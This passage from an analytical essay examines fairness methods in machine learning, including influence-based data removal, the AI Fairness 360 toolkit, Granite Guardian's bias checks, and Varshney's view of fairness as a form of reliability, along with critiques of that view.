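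Give every record n a weight wₙ, which is 1 if the record is in the training data and 0 if it is not. Let θ be the model's parameters after training, gₙ the gradient of the model's error on record n, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average error, which describes how sharply the error curves around θ. A small change in wₙ moves the parameters by −H⁻¹gₙ per unit of weight. If M is the fairness gap on a validation set, the influence of record n on that gap is

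Iₙ = −∇Mᵀ H⁻¹ gₙ

A positive value means that the record widens the gap. Removing a set of such records gives the new parameters

θ_fair = θ + Σ H⁻¹gₘ

with the sum running over the removed records m. If 500 records each had an influence of 0.0003, removing them all should narrow the gap by about 0.15.

For a model with a million parameters, H would have a trillion entries, so Sattigeri and colleagues avoid storing it. They approximate the product H⁻¹∇M once, in a pass through the training records, and then multiply it by each record's gradient. They rank the records by influence and remove them from the top down until the gap on the validation set stops shrinking. Removing every record with a positive influence works less well, because the approximation gets worse as the new parameters move further from the old.

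The first tests used a small neural network on two datasets: Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, and Coverage, which records public health insurance among Black and white Californians in 2014, with race as the protected attribute. Removing the 500 most influential records reduced the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions from 0.18 to 0.01 on Adult and from 0.22 to 0.01 on Coverage. Over ten runs, the method consistently left smaller gaps than two in-processing and two post-processing methods. Applying one of these other methods to the adjusted model often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than using that method alone.

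A harder test used CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. The disadvantaged group consisted of comments that annotators had tagged with the identity "Muslim". The team kept the language model BERT fixed and trained only a small addition, either a classifier on top or a few artificial input tokens.

| Trained addition to BERT | Balanced accuracy, before and after | Gap between groups, before and after |
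|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 58.4%, 57.1% | 0.246, 0.011 |
| Non-linear classifier | 59.3%, 58.6% | 0.261, 0.008 |
| 4 tokens | 57.5%, 55.2% | 0.268, 0.042 |
| 8 tokens | 58.2%, 56.4% | 0.254, 0.071 |
| 10 tokens | 58.3%, 56.6% | 0.234, 0.089 |

A simpler approach, which penalizes the gap during training, left gaps of 0.185 with the linear classifier and 0.054 with the non-linear one. When the team aimed for equal error rates instead of equal rates of toxic labels, the linear classifier's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 58.6%.

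Sattigeri and colleagues conclude that the method does not substantially reduce predictive performance. This understates the loss for the token versions, which were already only a little better than guessing. The version with four tokens lost 2.3 of its 7.5 points above chance, nearly a third. This loss matters because a smaller gap does not by itself show that a classifier is useful; one that labelled every comment harmless would have no gap.

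Unlike the method of Lohia and colleagues, that of Sattigeri and colleagues does not require people's group membership at decision time, but it does require the training data, the model's gradients and a twice-differentiable error function. A bank that buys its scoring model from a vendor has none of these, and Sattigeri and colleagues leave black-box models to future work.

### Evidence from use

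The developers of the toolkit or of one of the competing methods ran each of the comparisons above. Bellamy and colleagues and Lohia and colleagues both found that reject option classification greatly reduces gaps between groups but can lower accuracy, and that equalized odds post-processing does little for the disparate impact ratio. But both teams worked at IBM with the same code and largely the same datasets, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than the same results from two separate laboratories would be. Outside IBM, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues compared several methods in 2018, and Bellamy and colleagues cite that study for their view that nobody had yet established which metrics and corrections are best. Celis and colleagues found that optimized pre-processing could not handle 19 attributes, which is another reason not to generalize from small datasets.

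Outside researchers have also studied the tools. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) notes that AI Fairness 360 often wins praise for its breadth and depth. But Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, cite earlier research with industry practitioners, which found that existing fairness tools do not fully meet their needs.

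Mim and colleagues examined 61 open-source fairness projects and found that 53% became inactive within three years. Projects from companies and other non-academic organisations were the most consistently active. AI Fairness 360 has lasted much longer than three years, though work on it has slowed.

IBM moved AI Fairness 360 to LF AI, a Linux Foundation organisation for open-source AI projects, in July 2020. The Linux Foundation counts 389 contributors from 48 organisations, but a few people did most of the programming. According to Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, Samuel Hoffman, one of the toolkit's original authors at IBM, made 160 of its 358 recorded code changes. The same page shows only two changes in its latest twelve-month count. The latest release listed by RepositoryStats is from April 2024, while Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/AIF360* lists a code update in November 2025 and 210 open issues.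 The toolkit had few active maintainers at the start of 2026, though Ecosyste.ms recorded more than 21,000 downloads a month.

Bellamy and colleagues write that their metrics concern distributive justice, meaning who receives which benefits, and leave out other kinds of justice, such as compensation for harm. Sattigeri and colleagues call bias mitigation algorithms "one narrow sliver" of the possible interventions, most of which require changes in policy.

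### Bias in generated text

The model applied to CivilComments reads text but still outputs a yes or a no. A chatbot writes free text, so there is no rate of favourable outcomes to compare between groups. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, including Varshney, 2024) uses a second model to judge the text, which again gives a yes-or-no answer.

Granite Guardian is a family of models that check users' messages to a language model and its replies. Each check combines the text with a definition of one risk, and the Granite Guardian model outputs whether that risk is present. One of the risks is social bias, defined as prejudice based on identity or characteristics. An example of a biased answer describes one invented people, the Karethians, as resilient leaders and another, the Dravaren, as nurturing and better suited to supporting roles. An organisation can also write its own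 definition, for instance to check specifically for caste prejudice.

To train the models, Padhi and colleagues first had people label 7,000 pairs of prompts and responses, with three people judging each pair independently. Agreement on bias was 0.873 for prompts and 0.870 for responses, compared with 0.725 and 0.670 for jailbreaking, or trying to trick a model into misbehaving. The team then used an early version of Granite Guardian to find 1,000 more examples for which its predictions were least certain, and had people label those too. The 18 annotators the team describes all lived in the United States, so their agreement is a poor guide to what readers in India or Kenya would consider prejudiced.

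Granite Guardian reached an AUC of 0.871 on public benchmarks for harmful content. That figure covers violence, profanity and other harms as well as social bias, so it does not measure how often the models miss bias. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still lists bias among the risks that a later version, Granite Guardian 4.1, detects.

The change of method also changes what counts as bias. The measures in AI Fairness 360 compare many decisions across groups, while Granite Guardian checks one text at a time. If a chatbot wrote slightly warmer job references for men than for women, each letter could pass the check, and the difference would show only when someone compared the men's letters with the women's.

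## The argument that fairness is part of reliability

The methods in AI Fairness 360 treat discrimination as a separate fault, with its own measures and corrections. Since 2016, Varshney has also held a more general view, in which a model that discriminates has the same kind of fault as one that breaks down when the economy changes or when someone tampers with its training data. On this view, all three are unreliable because they learned from data that differ from the data they should have learned from.

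### Fairness as a safety reserve

The argument starts with a definition of safety. Engineers usually define safety separately for each product. For example, a toy is safe if it has no lead paint, and a road is safe if its curves are not too sharp. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) borrows a general definition from the literature on risk. A harm is an unwanted outcome whose severity for people exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty means not knowing those probabilities for lack of information that someone could in principle obtain. Safety means reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty.

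Ordinary machine learning deals only with risk. An algorithm searches for the model with the lowest average error on its training records. With enough records, this average approaches the true expected error, but only if the records come from the same distribution as the data the model will be used on. The records may come from a different distribution, or include nobody who resembles a particular person. Varshney and Alemzadeh give the example of an employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion, for whom a model's prediction about resigning would be a guess.

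The usual measures of error also don't account for harm. In a project on loans for solar panels in rural India, the data included applicants' surnames, which indicate religion and caste. Varshney and Alemzadeh call using surnames a potential hazard, even if it makes predictions more accurate.

Engineers often prepare for unknown conditions by adding a reserve, such as a boiler wall thicker than it needs to be. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, Varshney described a limit on disparate impact as "a type of safety reserve", because it keeps the risks for different groups close together. If the limit applies to harms, it should look something like this:

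average harm to the protected group / average harm to everyone else ≤ 5/4

Varshney and Alemzadeh instead give the ratio a minimum of 4/5, which appears to be a slip. A minimum makes sense for favourable outcomes, as in the 80% rule, but a minimum on harms would only stop the protected group from doing much better than others. Their formula also uses each group's total harm, so it could miss severe harm to a small minority. The talk avoids the second problem by comparing conditional risks, which are averages within each group.

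The analogy with a boiler is loose. A thicker wall protects against unforeseen pressures, whereas a limit on the ratio compares two risks that a lender can already estimate. A lender could also meet the limit by treating both groups equally badly. The definition of harm also leaves out some discrimination. Varshney and Alemzadeh decide that a biased algorithm showing someone an advertisement for a lower-paid job is not a safety issue because the harm is delayed and hypothetical, though most people would still call it unfair.

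### Three kinds of mismatch

By 2019 Varshney had a more specific reason for grouping fairness with other technical problems. Writing that year in the magazine XRDS, he compares training data to the ingredients of processed food and describes three problems with it. In dataset shift, the world has changed since someone collected the data, or the sample never represented it well. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful records. In bias, the data reflect a reality that puts some people at a systematic disadvantage, whereas for fairness, Varshney writes, "training data should not capture what is, but what could be". All three are mismatches between the training distribution and the desired one.

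The three problems share some remedies. A standard correction for dataset shift weights each record by its probability under the desired distribution divided by its probability in the training data. Reweighing, a fairness method in AI Fairness 360, applies the same correction with a desired distribution in which outcomes do not depend on group. When the desired distribution is uncertain, Varshney suggests choosing the model with the highest worst-case accuracy across several candidate distributions.

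*On Mismatched Detection and Safe, Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2020) divides trust into four dimensions: basic accuracy, reliability, human interaction and aligned purpose. Accuracy and reliability together make a system safe. Fairness comes under reliability, alongside distribution shift and data poisoning. Varshney's 2022 book follows the same order.

Varshney's 2022 slides, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming*, compare these dimensions with three lists of what makes people trustworthy. Only one of the lists mentions fairness in the matching column, so the comparison gives the classification little support. The slides also put value alignment under human interaction, although specifying a fair distribution requires first deciding on some values.

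### Mismatched hypothesis testing

The mathematics behind the 2020 paper is hypothesis testing, the choice between two explanations of noisy evidence. Suppose an employer sees one test score, x, for each applicant. Unqualified applicants' scores follow a distribution P₀ and qualified applicants' scores follow P₁. If the two kinds of applicant are equally common and both kinds of error are equally costly, the best rule is to accept an applicant when

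P₁(x) / P₀(x) ≥ 1

If both distributions are normal with variance 1, and their means are 1 and 4, the rule accepts scores of 2.5 or more. It makes the wrong decision for 6.7% of applicants.

The test is mismatched if the employer derives the rule from one pair of distributions and applies it to people from another. Suppose next year's test is harder and everyone scores one point lower. The best cut-off is now 1.5, but an employer who still uses 2.5 will reject 31% of qualified applicants, and the overall error will rise to 15.7%. An attacker could cause similar damage by planting records that move the cut-off. With bias, the employer fits the rule to recorded scores that are not the ones it should fit.

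### Discrimination from coarse categories

Hypothesis testing can also explain how someone might discriminate without hostility. *Decision Making With Quantized Priors Leads to Discrimination*, by Lav and Kush Varshney, applies it to decisions such as police arrests. When guilt and innocence are not equally likely, the best threshold for the ratio of probabilities is

(1 − π)/π × cost of a wrongful arrest / cost of a missed offender

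where π is the probability of guilt before the officer sees the evidence. Ideally, each suspect would have a separate threshold. In *Decision Making With Quantized Priors Leads to Discrimination* (2017), decision makers have only a few thresholds, because people remember imprecisely and have seen a limited number of cases. An earlier paper, *Quantization of prior probabilities for hypothesis testing*, works out how to choose the categories so that the expected cost of this imprecision is as small as possible, and applies the result to segregated populations.

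In an invented example, an officer uses the two distributions above for the strength of evidence against innocent and guilty suspects, and considers both errors equally bad. For an innocent person with π = 0.1, the right threshold is 9 and the chance of a wrongful arrest is 1.3%. But if the officer knows few people of that person's race and puts them all in one category with π = 0.3, the threshold drops to 2.3 and the chance of a wrongful arrest nearly triples, to 3.7%.

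Someone in the same category with π = 0.5 would benefit from the imprecision, so coarse categories don't harm everyone in them. The 2017 model therefore adds assumptions about social behaviour and the losses from errors, and with these it predicts the own-race bias that several econometric studies have found. This is good support for Varshney's view that a lack of information can cause discrimination, but it doesn't show that the officers in those studies were unprejudiced.

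### Fairness and accuracy on biased data

If bias is a mismatch, accuracy on biased data is a questionable measure of success. This is the main point of a paper from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning by Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* They ask why making a model fairer so often makes it less accurate, and use Chernoff information to measure how easy it is to separate qualified from unqualified people in a group:

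C(P₀, P₁) = −min log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u

The minimum is over u between 0 and 1, and the sum is over all values of x (for continuous scores it becomes an integral). The sum measures how much the distributions overlap. If they are identical, C is 0, and the less they overlap, the larger C is. The best rule's error is at most e^(−C), so a higher C generally allows better accuracy. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means d apart, C = d²/8, so C is 0.5 when the means are 2 apart and 2 when they are 4 apart.

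In Dutta and colleagues' example, the mean exam score in the advantaged group A is 0 for unqualified people and 4 for qualified people. In the disadvantaged group B the means are 1 and 4, so the exam separates qualified from unqualified people less well. The error rates below follow from these distributions.

| Group and data | Cut-off | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Overall error |
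|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, recorded scores | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| B, recorded scores | 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| B, recorded scores | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| B, ideal scores | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The most accurate cut-off for group B is 2.5 (the paper misprints it as 1.5), but it rejects qualified people at nearly three times the rate of group A's cut-off. Lowering it to 2 equalizes the rejection rates for qualified people, which is the goal of equal opportunity, but raises group B's overall error from 6.7% to 9.1%. The employer could instead raise group A's cut-off, which would reduce accuracy in that group. Dutta and colleagues prove that some such loss of accuracy is unavoidable whenever the groups differ in Chernoff information.

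They then prove that there are always ideal distributions for group B that remove the conflict. In the example, unqualified people in group B would have a mean score of 0 instead of 1. The same cut-off of 2 is then both fair and the most accurate rule for group B.

The proof assumes that the employer knows the distributions exactly, as if from unlimited data, and may use a different rule for each group, which can count as disparate treatment. It defines fairness as equal opportunity, which it measures through bounds on the error rates. The main results also assume that half of each group is qualified, though an appendix discusses other proportions. The most important assumption is that the recorded outcomes are correct and only the features are biased.

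That last assumption limits what the theorem can explain about optimized pre-processing. Dutta and colleagues suggest that such methods lose accuracy on the original data because they aim at a different, ideal dataset. This may partly explain the losses measured in 2017. But on COMPAS the method mainly changed the outcomes, which the theorem assumes are correct.

The existence of ideal distributions is also weak evidence that a rule is fair. Suppose the employer sets group B's cut-off at 3.5 and so rejects 31% of the group's qualified applicants. This rule has ideal distributions too. If the means in group B were 1.5 and 5.5, a cut-off of 3.5 would be the most accurate and would give both groups the same error rates. The theorem excludes this rule only because it also requires equal opportunity on the recorded scores. Dutta and colleagues therefore assume fairness rather than derive it.

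They acknowledge that the ideal distributions are not unique and propose choosing the pair closest to the recorded data. This sensibly avoids needless changes, but the closest pair may not be what an unbiased exam would have produced.

Their third result is more useful to an employer because it concerns accuracy in the real world. Collecting another feature improves the separation in group B if and only if the feature contains information about who is qualified that the existing features lack. In the example, a second test with means of 1 and 2 raises group B's Chernoff information from 1.125 to 1.25. With equal opportunity still required, the share of unqualified people who are accepted would fall from 15.9% to about 12.3%. Extra tests could burden the group they are meant to help, but Dutta and colleagues reply that employers can collect the feature for everyone, and that many applicants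 would welcome an interview after a simple résumé check.

### Whether the remedies help one another

Even if fairness and robustness are both parts of reliability, improving one often doesn't improve the other. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews studies in which fairness corrections gave underrepresented groups more influence on a model and thereby made those groups more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that cause a wrong output. Training a model to resist such attacks can also widen differences in accuracy between classes.

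Other protections can also conflict with fairness. Differentially private training limits how much a model can reveal about any one record, and also how much each record can change the model. This tends to reduce the influence of people for whom the model's predictions are already poor, often members of small groups.

Cresswell deliberately looks for harmful interactions, so the review cannot establish how common they are. It also cites one study in which carefully chosen corrections improved both fairness and robustness. In a 2021 study, Moninder Singh, Varshney and colleagues compared several types of model on accuracy, fairness, explainability and robustness, and found that none did well on all four. These findings are consistent with the mathematics of mismatch, since moving data towards one desired distribution can move them away from another. A company that has made its model robust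 to dataset shift still has to test it separately for fairness.

### Who chooses the desired distribution

The most serious difficulty with Varshney's classification is that the desired distribution means something different in dataset shift than in fairness. In dataset shift it is the actual distribution of the people the model will serve, which a lender can eventually check by collecting new data, but in fairness someone often has to choose it. *FactSheets* (2018), a proposal for standard documentation of AI services that Varshney co-wrote, recognises this difference. It says the desired distribution is usually the one met in operation, but may also be an idealized one that reflects social norms, policies or regulations.

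Varshney and Alemzadeh define epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. That covers some kinds of bias. If a credit score understates some people's ability to repay, better measurement could reveal their actual ability. But data can't determine whether a lender should compensate for poverty that really does make people less able to repay. So treating fairness as part of reliability works well for errors of measurement and sampling, but poorly for disputes about what people deserve.

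More broadly, Andrew Selbst and colleagues argued in 2019 that computer scientists who separate a model from its social setting can fail to consider the whole system that is supposed to be fair. They also argued that these scientists can mistake a mathematical definition of fairness for its full meaning, which people contest and settle through social and legal processes. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a review of research on people who face several kinds of discrimination at once, similarly warns that fixing a model's fairness problem does not fix the social conditions behind it.

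With the nonprofit Alabama Appleseed and another organisation, Varshney's team analysed court fines in Jefferson County, Alabama, to find groups of people who received unusually large ones. Varshney told Humans of AI that the work had led to a pilot programme in which defendants could pay a flat $100 instead. This remedy changed the fines themselves, which no adjustment to a model's training data could have done.

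Varshney also co-wrote *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* (Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues, 2023), which challenges the idea of trustworthiness as a technical property and argues that distrust of AI can be entirely reasonable. Trusting a system means accepting being vulnerable to it, and people with little money or security have more to lose if it fails them. Someone whose community has suffered from discriminatory policing also has good reason to distrust software that helps the police, even if the software passes every fairness test. Knowles and colleagues conclude that developers should first make sure that the most disadvantaged people stand to gain more than they risk. A model could be reliable in the sense of the 2020 paper and still not meet this standard, because it may reliably serve an institution that treats people unjustly.

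In the later paper *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), Varshney proposes that the people affected by large language models should choose the models' values. The proposal also bears on who should define a fair distribution. Varshney argues that a few powerful companies impose their own, mostly Western, morality on everyone who uses their models. Varshney draws instead on a distinction in Hindu thought between sādhāraṇa-dharma, norms that apply to everyone, such as telling the truth, and viśeṣa-dharma, norms that depend on a person's situation. A doctor, for example, may lie to spare a patient a shock. Varshney wants models to be open enough, and cheap enough to adjust, for communities to add their own norms.

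In the same paper, Varshney responds to the charge of oversimplifying. He acknowledges the traps of abstraction but describes himself as a "technological solutionist" who is better at creating than at reflecting. This is candid but does not answer the criticism.

Letting communities decide is better than leaving the choice to whoever prepares the data. But members of a community disagree with each other, and some communities have discriminatory norms. Varshney reports the objection that Hindu society has oppressed Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy, and cites the reply that caste can be separated from Hinduism. He dismisses as paternalistic the worry that his approach permits too much moral relativism, and says decolonial work should dismantle such arguments.

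The solar loans show why the worry needs a fuller answer. If most people in a village saw nothing wrong with a lender using surnames, the lower-caste applicants it turned away would need protection from their own community's values. A general norm against harming others could protect them. But Varshney's account allows particular norms to modify general ones, as when a soldier who believes in non-harm kills in battle, so someone would still have to decide which norm prevails.
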